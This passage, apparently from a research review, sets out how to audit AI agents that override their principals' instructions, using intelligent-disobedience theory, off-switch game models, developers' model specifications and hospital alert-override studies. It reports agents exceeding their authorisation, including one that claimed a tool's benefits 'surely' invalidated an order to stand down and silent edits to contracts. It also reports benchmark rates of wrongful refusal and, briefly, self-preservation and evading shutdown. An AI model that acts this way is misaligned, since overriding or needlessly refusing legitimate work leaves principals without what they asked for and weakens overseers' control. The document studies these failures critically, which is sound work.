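Mirsky argues that a good teammate must sometimes override an instruction. She describes a five-step procedure, developed with Peter Stone, for what they call intelligent disobedience:

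1. The agent keeps track of standing goals, such as the safety of the person it is guiding.
2. It works out what the person wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the person plans to achieve that.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with the person's aims or the standing goals.
5. If there is a conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

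A guide robot might receive a command to take a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage. At the fifth step, the robot could suggest another route before they reach the crossing. Overriding is therefore the last resort, even in a theory that favours disobedience.

To limit overrides, Mirsky would also begin with settings where the agent and the human fully share their objectives, define clearly when the agent may act alone, and leave ultimate control with human designers. She warns that people could exploit an agent's capacity to disobey to get past its safeguards. An override that contradicts human intuition may also erode trust even when the outcome is good, which is close to the harm that concerns Zhang and colleagues.

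Both sides accept the guide dog's refusal to step in front of an approaching car, because the refusal is correct, the dog's training permits it, and there is no time for discussion. AuthorizationBench contains no comparable emergency, because its agents can always consult the principal.

The conflict is real in some of Mirsky's other examples. One is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Nothing is urgent, and the software could raise the point again. The correction is a failure by Zhang and colleagues' standard, and it resembles the changes that AlShikh counted against models drafting contracts.

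A harder example is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence during a fire to carry explosives out of the building. Under a strict rule, this would be unwarranted, though the owner would probably be grateful. The owner could avoid the problem by authorising such actions in advance, as guide dog trainers do.

### Formal models of obedience

Game theory gives a more exact account of when an agent should defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell model a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

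Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. If the robot decides alone, the most it can expect is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. A rational human who knows $U$ will allow the action only when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. It is always true that

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot believes that $U$ might be positive or negative.

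In the newsletter example, let $U$ be the gain from changing the price to €40 and sending the email, compared with sending it as written. The agent thinks a typing error and a sale are equally likely. Correcting an error would gain 10 units, and spoiling a sale would lose 6. Making the change without asking is therefore worth 2 units on average. Asking first is worth 5, because the owner will stop the change if there is a sale.

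This advantage depends on how reliable the owner's answer is. If she replies in a hurry and is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth 1.8 units, slightly less than acting alone. The basic model also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the human is available, but the human is often unavailable when an agent works overnight.

An agent that is certain €4 is an error also expects to gain nothing by asking, and it expects to lose something if it thinks the owner might answer wrongly. The model includes no check on whether that certainty is justified, so an overconfident agent would conclude that it should go ahead without asking. The agent in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* gave this kind of explanation when it wrote that a tool's benefits "surely" invalidated an order to stand down.

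In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell study a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. The robot can't improve on obedience if the human always gives the best order, but if the human sometimes makes mistakes, acting on the inferred preferences can work better than following every order literally.

That result supports some overriding, but only if the robot's model of the human includes everything that matters to her. Suppose the newsletter agent's model includes the owner's interest in revenue but not her need to empty her storeroom by Friday. The agent will treat her clearance sale as a mistake. A robot with an incomplete model like this can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots might decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

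In both models, the human is a useful source of information about what is good for her. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) starts instead from the guide dog's situation, where the human can't see the danger. At each step a leader proposes an action, and a follower either obeys, and the action happens, or disobeys, and nothing changes. The leader knows which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one.

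The follower's best strategy in a single step is to block harmful actions and obey the rest. Over several steps, the leader and follower can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a group of states in which no action reaches the goal and no harmless action leads out. The follower can keep scoring there by repeatedly blocking harmful proposals, while the leader stays safe but makes no progress. If the goal is reachable, the leader can avoid the trap by continuing to propose actions that lead towards the goal.

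The trap comes from the scoring, which rewards the follower for each harm it blocks. An audit that gave an agent credit for each correct override could create a similar incentive, because the agent would score best when it received many bad instructions.

The game also assumes that the follower is never mistaken about harm and that the surroundings don't change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and might let a harmful action through. A faulty follower might also repeatedly block a harmless action, and the leader couldn't appeal because the game doesn't let the players discuss anything.

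The three models' conclusions differ largely because their assumptions about who knows what differ. A guide dog knows more about the traffic than its handler does, but a shop owner knows better than her agent whether she wants a sale. A reviewer should therefore check what kind of information an override relied on. An agent has a stronger case if it saw a fact that the principal could not see than if it guessed what she wanted, since she could have told it that herself.

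### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, application developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Under this ranking, a model should decline a user's instruction that conflicts with anything above it. This settles in advance some questions about when a model is entitled to override an instruction.

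A model may also push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the model should ask before it does anything with serious consequences. In the newsletter example, the model would message the owner before noon.

OpenAI's rules on acting alone are stricter. The user and the agent should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent must stay within that scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. It must not pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for example by reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative.

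The company also recommends recording the scope in structured fields, such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. An auditor would then not have to reconstruct what the principal had allowed. OpenAI added the rules on scope in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which list no change to them in later revisions up to August 2026.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but must make clear that it is not helping. The document calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should not take actions that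 could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. It also should not undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop, even when confident in its reasoning.

Askell and Carlsmith also fault an AI for helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. By that standard, the silent edits that AlShikh found in the Claude models' work were unwarranted even where they improved a contract.

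The difference between the two approaches matters for an audit because, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, violations of clear rules are easier to identify than failures of judgement. Given a trace and a record of the agreed scope, a reviewer can often tell whether an agent broke OpenAI's rule. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether an agent used good judgement. Neither document is evidence of how models behave, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification.

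### Criteria for judging an agent's override

The criteria below combine the medical standards, the formal models and the developers' rules. They are a proposal, and auditors would need to pilot them as Alsaidan and colleagues did theirs. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, a review of 44 articles, is a partial precedent from medicine. An expert panel chose five criteria for assessing an interaction: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and evidence. Severity and evidence apply directly to agents. Consultation and disclosure matter more for agents than for doctors, because an agent is acting in place of someone who could have made the decision herself.

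- The evidence available to the agent at the time supported its view that the instruction was unsound.
- Following the instruction would probably have caused severe harm to the principal or someone else.
- The matter was urgent, so the harm would have occurred before the principal could step in.
- The harm would have been hard to reverse, and the override was easier to reverse.
- The agent tried to consult the principal, or had no time to do so.
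- The agent chose the least intrusive option that would prevent the harm.
- The agent promptly told the principal what it had done and why.

If the principal had already authorised the override, the agent doesn't have to show severity, urgency or an attempt at consultation, because the principal has decided those points. The reviewer should still check the evidence, the choice of option and the disclosure. Without authorisation, an override should meet all seven criteria. These criteria allow some overrides in emergencies, whereas OpenAI's rule on scope allows them only if a higher-ranking rule forbids the instructed action. An auditor who adopts OpenAI's standard should remove this emergency exception. Neither developer lets an agent override a legitimate command to stop because the agent is confident in its own judgment.

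Openly refusing usually needs less justification than substituting a different action, because the principal learns of the refusal at once and can often get the task done another way. Refusal still has drawbacks, and OpenAI tells its models to refuse only when the ranking of instructions requires it.

Reviewers can easily apply the consultation criterion too strictly. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. Consultation may not have caused the difference, because agents that ask may be more cautious in other ways. Both developers warn against asking too often. OpenAI is concerned that users who have to confirm trivial actions will start to approve everything automatically. A reviewer should expect consultation when the agent has real doubt about an action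 with serious consequences, but not before every step.

In the newsletter example, suppose the owner has forbidden delays without her approval and is on a flight at noon. The agent has good evidence of a pricing error, but advertising a coat at too low a price is not a severe harm, and she can send a correction when she lands. The agent should send the email on time and leave her a message about the price.

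Suppose the draft also has a spreadsheet of customers' home addresses attached by mistake. Sending it would expose many people at once and could not be undone, whereas the newsletter can go out a few hours late. Holding the email and telling the owner immediately would meet all seven criteria. Removing the spreadsheet and sending the rest would prevent the same harm, but the agent would be altering and sending her newsletter without her approval when both could wait until she landed.

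## Judging the instruction and the response together

An audit that starts from a list of overrides misses the bad instructions that an agent followed, so reviewers also need to read cases without an override. Some medical researchers have done this by sampling from all alerts, including those that doctors accepted, and judging each alert separately from the doctor's response.

### Four outcomes of an alert

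McCoy tested this approach at Vanderbilt University Hospital in a doctoral dissertation, *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (2010). Each case has one of four outcomes. When the alert is appropriate, a good response from the doctor is a success, and a bad one, usually a failure to act on the alert, is non-adherence. When the alert is inappropriate, a good response is a justifiable override, and a bad one, such as stopping a drug that the patient needs, is unintended harm. The wrong decision is labeled unintended harm whether or not the patient suffers from it.

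The hospital's software issued an alert when a patient's creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally remove, rose sharply while the patient was on a drug that can damage the kidneys or that the kidneys clear. McCoy drew 300 cases at random, which contained alerts about 487 drug orders. Kidney specialists judged 391 of the alerts appropriate and 96 inappropriate. The alerts they judged inappropriate often involved a change in kidney function that was too small to matter or a dose the doctor had already adjusted. The specialists also judged 82 of the responses to the alerts wrong.

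McCoy had expected inappropriate alerts to lead doctors into bad decisions, but only 8 of the 82 wrong responses followed one. The other 74 were mostly failures to act on an appropriate alert. The override rate would have made the doctors look much worse. According to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news report on the journal article that McCoy and colleagues published from this work, doctors initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts, or 82%. But they changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, which means that many had put off acting on the alert rather than rejected it.

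Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, used the same framework in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They chose 20 drug alerts that doctors there often overrode, then sampled 200 cases the software had logged as overridden and 182 it had logged as accepted. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient.

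| Outcome | Alert | Response | Kidney alerts at Vanderbilt | Emergency alerts in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Appropriate | Right | 317 | 13 |
| Non-adherence | Appropriate | Wrong | 74 | 15 |
| Justifiable override | Inappropriate | Right | 88 | 340 |
| Unintended harm | Inappropriate | Wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Undecided | Inappropriate | Unclear | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | 487 | 382 |

Reviewers judged a larger share of responses right in Seoul (92.4%) than at Vanderbilt (83%), but the doctors in Seoul responded properly to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%), compared with 317 of 391 (81%) at Vanderbilt. A logged acceptance also didn't mean that an alert had been worth heeding. Only 7.7% of the alerts logged as accepted were relevant, compared with 7.0% of those logged as overridden.

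### The same table for agents

For an agent, the auditor asks whether the instruction was sound and whether the agent followed it.

| | Agent followed it | Agent overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound instruction | Correct compliance | Unwarranted override |
| Unsound instruction | Missed override | Warranted override |

An instruction is sound if, by the audit's standard, the agent should have followed it, so the order to send the newsletter can be sound despite the pricing error. The bottom-right cell needs a further check, because an agent can rightly decline an instruction and then do something else it had no permission to do.

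The table has no cell for an agent that asks before it acts, so an auditor should count those cases separately. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, includes "over-escalation", in which an agent asks for confirmation when it should clearly have gone ahead. "Agreement bias", another failure in the taxonomy, produces missed overrides because the agent goes along with a user's mistaken premise despite the evidence.

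*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' behaviour in nearly the same way. Its benchmark tests agents on simulated office and technical work that averages about 15 turns, and the user often tries to talk the agent into breaking a policy. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a confidential financial report to an outsider without the required approval. In the matching "safe twin", the user asks it to send the same report to an authorised colleague, so an agent that refuses both requests has not shown that it can tell them apart.

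Among the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the prohibited action in 4% of the adversarial runs, compared with 7% for Llama-3.3-70B. But it wrongly refused 17% of the permitted tasks, compared with 10% for Llama. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates on both measures, at 2% and 7%, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest, at 58% and 33%.

An auditor also has to decide when to record the response, because it may change. In Seoul, doctors often dropped an order when the alert appeared and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these as overrides, which raised the total from the 200 in the log to 355. At least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts were therefore overrides. Agents can do the opposite, refusing at first and complying later. In *BLINDSPOT*, GPT-5.6 Sol went on to comply in 5% of the runs where it initially refused a prohibited request,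 compared with 60% for Mistral Large 3. An auditor who stopped reading at the refusal would put those runs in the wrong cell.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents receive the same 1,000 instructions, of which 20 are unsound. Agent A overrides 60 and Agent B overrides 12.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted overrides | 15 | 10 |
| Unwarranted overrides | 45 | 2 |
| Missed overrides | 5 | 10 |
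| Correct compliance | 935 | 978 |
| Warranted share of overrides | 25% | 83% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

An auditor who reads only the overrides will find that three-quarters of Agent A's were mistakes and nearly all of Agent B's were warranted. Agent B looks far better, but it followed ten unsound instructions, twice as many as Agent A. Its owner wouldn't learn this from the audit because all ten are among the 988 instructions that nobody reviewed.

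Sensitivity alone is just as misleading. It favours Agent A, but it would also give a score of 100% to an agent that overrode every instruction. Agent A stops five more unsound instructions than Agent B but makes 43 more unwarranted overrides. Whether Agent A is better overall depends on how much worse a missed override is than an unwarranted one.

### Sampling the instructions that an agent followed

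Reviewers can often read every override, but they can rarely read every instruction the agent followed. If they sample the two groups at different rates, they have to correct for the difference.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients, so the 5 cancers suggest about 50 among all 400. Likewise, the 50 cancers found in the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans suggest about 67 among all 100. The corrected sensitivity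 is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The same method works for an agent. The auditor divides the instructions it followed into groups and has reviewers read a random sample from each. If group $j$ contains $N_j$ instructions, and reviewers read $n_j$ of them and find $m_j$ missed overrides, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_j N_j\,\frac{m_j}{n_j}.$$

Suppose reviewers treat the 988 instructions that Agent B followed as one group and read 100 of them at random. They can expect to find about one missed override, which would represent about ten in the whole group and give the correct sensitivity of 50%. But they have about a one-in-three chance of finding none, which would put the estimate at 100%. If they find two, the estimate drops to 34%. Cronin and Vickers find the same instability in their example, where having one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from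 77% to 87%.

Random selection is essential. If reviewers read 100 instructions and find one missed override, the total could be anything from 1 to 889, because any of the 888 instructions they have not read could be another. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on auditing the output of language models, distinguishes such limits from the much narrower margin of error that random sampling can justify. An auditor who reads only the cases that customers complained about cannot justify that narrower margin.

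Reviewers can get a steadier estimate by reading more of the cases that are likely to be unsound or to cause serious harm. Suppose a simple rule flags 88 of Agent B's 988 instructions because they involve payments, deletions or private data, and 8 of the 10 missed overrides are among them. If reviewers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged instructions, they will typically find four or five missed overrides. The chance of finding none falls from about one in three to less than one in a thousand. The estimate is valid even if the rule is inaccurate, provided that reviewers choose at random within each group and weight the results by the group's size.

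The estimate is weakest for the unflagged group, where each instruction that reviewers read represents 18. About one time in nine, they will find a missed override there, and that single case will add 18 to the estimated total. Auditors who need a precise figure have to read more of the unflagged cases.

Without the weights, oversampling exaggerates the problem. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives an example from machine translation of Pali, an ancient Indian language. The researchers drew 3,000 passages, deliberately including many that were likely to be wrong, and a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of them. After weighting the results to represent the full set of 46,479 passages, the researchers estimated the rate at 2.9%.

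Park and colleagues took ten overridden cases for each of the 20 drugs, although the sodium bicarbonate alert had appeared 2,125 times and the cefazolin alert 275 times. They did not weight their results to account for such differences, and they left out drug-interaction alerts. Their 7.3% therefore describes the cases they reviewed, not all the alerts in the emergency department.

A language model could read all 988 instructions, but its false alarms would then become the main problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives dominate the error when the thing one is counting is rare. Suppose 1% of the instructions that an agent followed were unsound, and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the sound ones. It will report a rate of about 2.9%, nearly three times the truth. If people check enough of the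 model's labels to estimate its two error rates, they can correct the figure:

$$\frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01.$$

Because auditors can rerun an agent, they can try to produce rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's failures more frequent, samples them, and estimates how often the original model fails. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures in most of the test cases. But some reweighted estimates were far too low when the amplified runs did not include the kinds of failure that the original model produced. Others were far too high because one rare failure had turned up once.

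### Base rates and benchmarks

A high share of right responses may show only that one answer is nearly always correct. In Seoul, a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors who treated the patients. Dismissing every kidney alert at Vanderbilt would have been right only 20% of the time. In the example, an agent that overrode all 1,000 instructions would be right 2% of the time. If it followed all of them, it would be right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for Agent A, but it would never stop an unsound instruction.

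Benchmarks complicate this further because their designers choose the base rate of prohibited requests. *BLINDSPOT* has more than 500 runs for each of its outcomes, so prohibited requests are probably far more common in it than in an ordinary office. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly refused in 78% of the adversarial runs and wrongly refused 7% of the permitted tasks. With equal numbers of adversarial runs and permitted tasks, about 92% of its refusals would be correct, but this would fall to about 19% if only 2% of requests were prohibited and the model behaved the same way.

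That 19% is not a forecast, because the model's behaviour would probably change too. Some of the permitted tasks are near copies of prohibited ones, so the model might wrongly refuse far fewer everyday requests. It would also meet fewer users who keep rewording a request until it gives in. AlShikh's test of business writing is an extreme case in the other direction. It contains only sound work orders, so the warranted share of overrides is zero for every model, however good its judgement.

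Some benchmark results can still help predict everyday behaviour if researchers weight them by how often each kind of request occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% relied mainly or solely on simple proportions, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. The review instead multiplies the failure rate for each kind of content by how often people request it in real use. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, failed to refuse about 17% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 15% of those about violence or extremism. After weighting, failures on sexual content were more than eight times as common as failures on violence or extremism, because people ask for sexual content much more often.

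To do the same for overrides, an auditor would need to know how often people give an agent each kind of unsound instruction. Reviewers could estimate this from a random sample of the instructions the agent receives at work, but no benchmark can provide it.

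## Expert review and agreement between reviewers

Every count in an audit of overrides depends on verdicts on individual cases. In adjudication, expert reviewers reach these verdicts by judging each case against a stated standard, and the auditor checks how far the reviewers agree. Hospital researchers have a fairly standard way of doing this, and most of it would work for AI agents' overrides.

### The steps of a review

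*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* followed the usual sequence in reviewing overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The researchers randomly selected 300 overrides, 200 from frequent overriders and 100 from other prescribers. One researcher applied written criteria and extracted relevant information from each patient's record. A physician then reviewed every case, and the two resolved disagreements by discussing them with a third reviewer. The reviewers knew that the sample might include frequent overriders but did not know any individual's override rate, so those rates could not influence their judgments. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.93.

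An audit of an agent's overrides could follow six steps:

1. Choose reviewers who between them know the subject, the principal's wishes and the agent's permissions.
2. Write the criteria and try them on a pilot sample. If reviewers disagree about the pilot cases, rewrite the criteria and leave those cases out of the final count.
3. Have at least two reviewers judge each case without seeing each other's verdicts. Both need the full trace, because a reviewer who reads only a colleague's summary will miss whatever it leaves out.
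4. Measure agreement on these first verdicts, before anyone discusses them.
5. Let the reviewers explain their verdicts to each other, and bring in a third reviewer if they still disagree.
6. Report how many cases needed a third reviewer and how many remained unresolved.

Auditors who are short of time can have the second reviewer read only some of the cases. In the study by Slight and colleagues, one pharmacist read all 338 charts and a physician independently read 80 of them, with a kappa of 0.84. The auditors then have to state which verdict the kappa covers. In this study it covers whether doctors had done what they promised, not the earlier screening, in which 68.2% of the overrides passed. Poly and colleagues list the 0.84 next to the 68.2% in their table, so a reader would wrongly take it as support for the 68.2%.

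### Who should judge an agent's override

The reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues list are mostly pharmacists and physicians, and none of the studies lists a patient as a reviewer. Relying on clinicians works because the reviewers mainly have to decide whether the override was medically sound. Reviewers of an AI agent's override have to decide both whether it was right and whether the agent was entitled to override the instruction, and few experts can answer both questions.

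In the case of the shop owner whose agent held back a newsletter that offered a coat for €4, someone who knows retail pricing can judge whether the evidence pointed to an error. The owner knows whether she had planned a sale and what she meant by her instructions. The person who set up the agent knows which tools and limits it had, and whether any standing instruction allowed it to delay a mailing.

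These people also have different interests. The pricing specialist may care mostly about the price and forgive an agent that got it right without permission. A specialist who works for the agent's developer has a business interest in finding few unwarranted overrides. The owner may prefer to blame the agent because she wrote the faulty newsletter, or she may excuse a breach that saved her money. Whoever set the permissions has a reason to insist that they were clear.

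One solution is to treat the owner as a witness, who writes down what she wanted and what she had allowed before she learns what the agent did. Two specialists then judge whether the agent was right, and two administrators who understand its permissions judge whether it was entitled to act. The auditor measures agreement separately for each question, because a specialist can find that the agent was right and an administrator can find that it had no permission without the two disagreeing. Counting such cases as disagreements would make the reviewers look unreliable. This suggested arrangement extends the hospital method, and an auditor would need to pilot it.

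### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 overrides.

| | Second reviewer: warranted | Second reviewer: unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: warranted | 90 | 4 |
| First reviewer: unwarranted | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100. But each of them calls 94 overrides warranted, and two people who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on about 89. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

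$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887, \qquad \kappa \approx 0.29.$$

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests thinking about kappa in terms of disagreement. The reviewers disagreed on 8 cases, and chance alone would have produced about 11 disagreements. They had 71% of the disagreement expected by chance, and kappa is the remaining 29%.

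The statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 has the same form but a different chance term. With two possible verdicts, and with $\pi$ as the average share of cases that the reviewers call warranted,

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06 = 0.113, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} \approx 0.91.$$

The two coefficients differ because kappa's chance term rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, while AC1's falls. If the reviewers had agreed on 46 warranted and 46 unwarranted overrides, with the same eight disagreements, both coefficients would be 0.84. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* explains that Gwet objects to kappa because its chance term can be anything from 0 to 1, when agreement by chance should never exceed 0.5.

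Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend always using AC1. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as a distortion, but their counts suggest that it reflected a real problem. One evaluator found no community trials, and the other two found 4 and 6, so the three never all agreed that a trial had randomised communities, despite the high AC1.

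AC1 can also be high when reviewers have not read the cases. If the two reviewers in the example had each called 94% of the overrides warranted at random, their kappa would be about 0 but their AC1 would be about 0.87, barely below their actual AC1 of 0.91. Because AC1 can be much higher than kappa for the same ratings, an auditor shouldn't describe it with the labels that people use for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one set of diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565, which would be labeled "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be labeled "substantial".

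The choice of agreement coefficient also matters in research on agents. To check the quality of AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators review 35 of its tasks. One approved all 35 and the other approved 33, so they agreed on 94.3%, and the paper reports an AC1 of 0.939. The same figures give a kappa of 0, which is harsh, since kappa is always 0 when one reviewer gives the same verdict every time and the other does not. With only two doubtful tasks in the sample, neither coefficient can show whether the annotators would recognise a bad task.

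An auditor should therefore publish the four counts in the table above, together with the agreement on each verdict. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate agreement on a category by dividing the number of cases that both reviewers put in it by the average number that each put there. The two reviewers agreed on 2 unwarranted overrides and each found 6, so their agreement on "unwarranted" is 33%. Their agreement on "warranted" is 90 out of 94, or 96%. They mostly agree on which overrides are warranted but not on which are unwarranted, and finding the unwarranted ones is a large part of the reason for the audit. *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports a similar pattern, with agreement of 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence.

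With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so the auditor also can't be sure that the reviewers agreed more than they would by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues estimate how many cases a study needs to measure agreement of around 80% to within five percentage points. If about 35% of the cases are positive, three reviewers would each have to judge 144 cases, and six would each need 111.

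With more than two reviewers, it helps to compare each pair. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians read 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings. One obstetrician calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that person, average agreement rises to 88%. The auditor would still have to find out whether the differing reviewer misread the criteria or was the only one to apply them properly.

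### High agreement under different rules

Agreement shows that reviewers applied the same rule in the same way, but the rule itself could still be wrong. In the review by Poly and colleagues, agreement within studies is high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Yet the review's summary reports that the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies.

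The review's summary ranges do not match its own table. For interaction alerts, the highest figure is 95% in the summary but 84% in the table. For kidney-dosing alerts, the summary gives a range of 27% to 87.5%, but the table includes a study with 12%. The study that found 0% for interaction alerts reports no kappa, but excluding studies that did not measure agreement hardly narrows the gap. One remaining study found 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, with a kappa of 0.89, and another found 84%, with a kappa of 0.79.

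Part of this gap may reflect a real difference between the settings. The 12% comes from the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues and the 84% from intensive care, where staff can watch a patient closely after a risky prescription. But Slight and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the outpatient study, judged 68.2% of interaction overrides in primary care warranted over the same three years. The samples in these two studies differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference between 12% and 68.2%. The criteria clearly matter, though, since the 68.2% drops to 43% if the doctor must also have carried out the promised precaution.

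Standard reference works also give conflicting severity ratings. Before a teaching hospital in Australia switched on its interaction alerts, staff took 45 drug pairs that the hospital's database classed as severe and looked them up in three others. Only 8 of the 45 pairs had a severe rating in all four databases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.03. Reviewers who relied on the same database could agree on nearly every case and still contradict reviewers who relied on a different one.

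The hospital then asked two clinical pharmacologists, two senior pharmacists and a geriatrician which alerts to use. They considered 13 alerts in the context of six real patients. Each expert gave an independent opinion before the group discussed the case, and a decision needed four of the five votes. They reached a decision on 12 of the 13 alerts, keeping nine and dropping three. They wanted four of the nine to appear only in certain circumstances. For example, they wanted a warning about combining enoxaparin with warfarin, two drugs that prevent clots, only if the patient's clotting test was already raised, the patient had kidney problems or the prescriber was a junior doctor.

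An earlier panel outside Australia could not agree to remove any of 86 alerts that doctors often overrode. Discussing real patients may have helped the Australian reviewers agree, although 13 alerts are too few to be sure. Reviewers may also agree after a discussion because they defer to a senior colleague, so an auditor should record the verdicts they gave beforehand.

An auditor could test the rule itself by asking a second panel to write its own criteria and judge the same overrides. Suppose one panel adopts OpenAI's strict rule on scope and the other allows an exception for emergencies. The reviewers within each panel might agree on every case, yet the two panels would report different rates of unwarranted overrides. A reader needs both rates to see how much of the result comes from the standard rather than the agent's behaviour.

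### AI models as reviewers

Experts can't read thousands of traces, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. To check the judge in AuthorizationBench, a person labelled 100 of the runs without knowing its verdicts. Their authorisation labels matched on 97 of those runs.

The effect on the benchmark's results depends on whether the three mismatches were misses or false alarms. Suppose the person found 20 runs in which the agent exceeded its authorisation. If the judge missed three of those, its sensitivity would be 85%, and the true rate across the benchmark would be about 23% instead of the reported 19.2%. If the judge instead raised three false alarms, the true rate would be about 16%. A check by one person also can't show whether a second person would have given the same labels.

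An automated check can give a high pass rate even when it misses nearly every defect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company runs to take food and drink orders. The company's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

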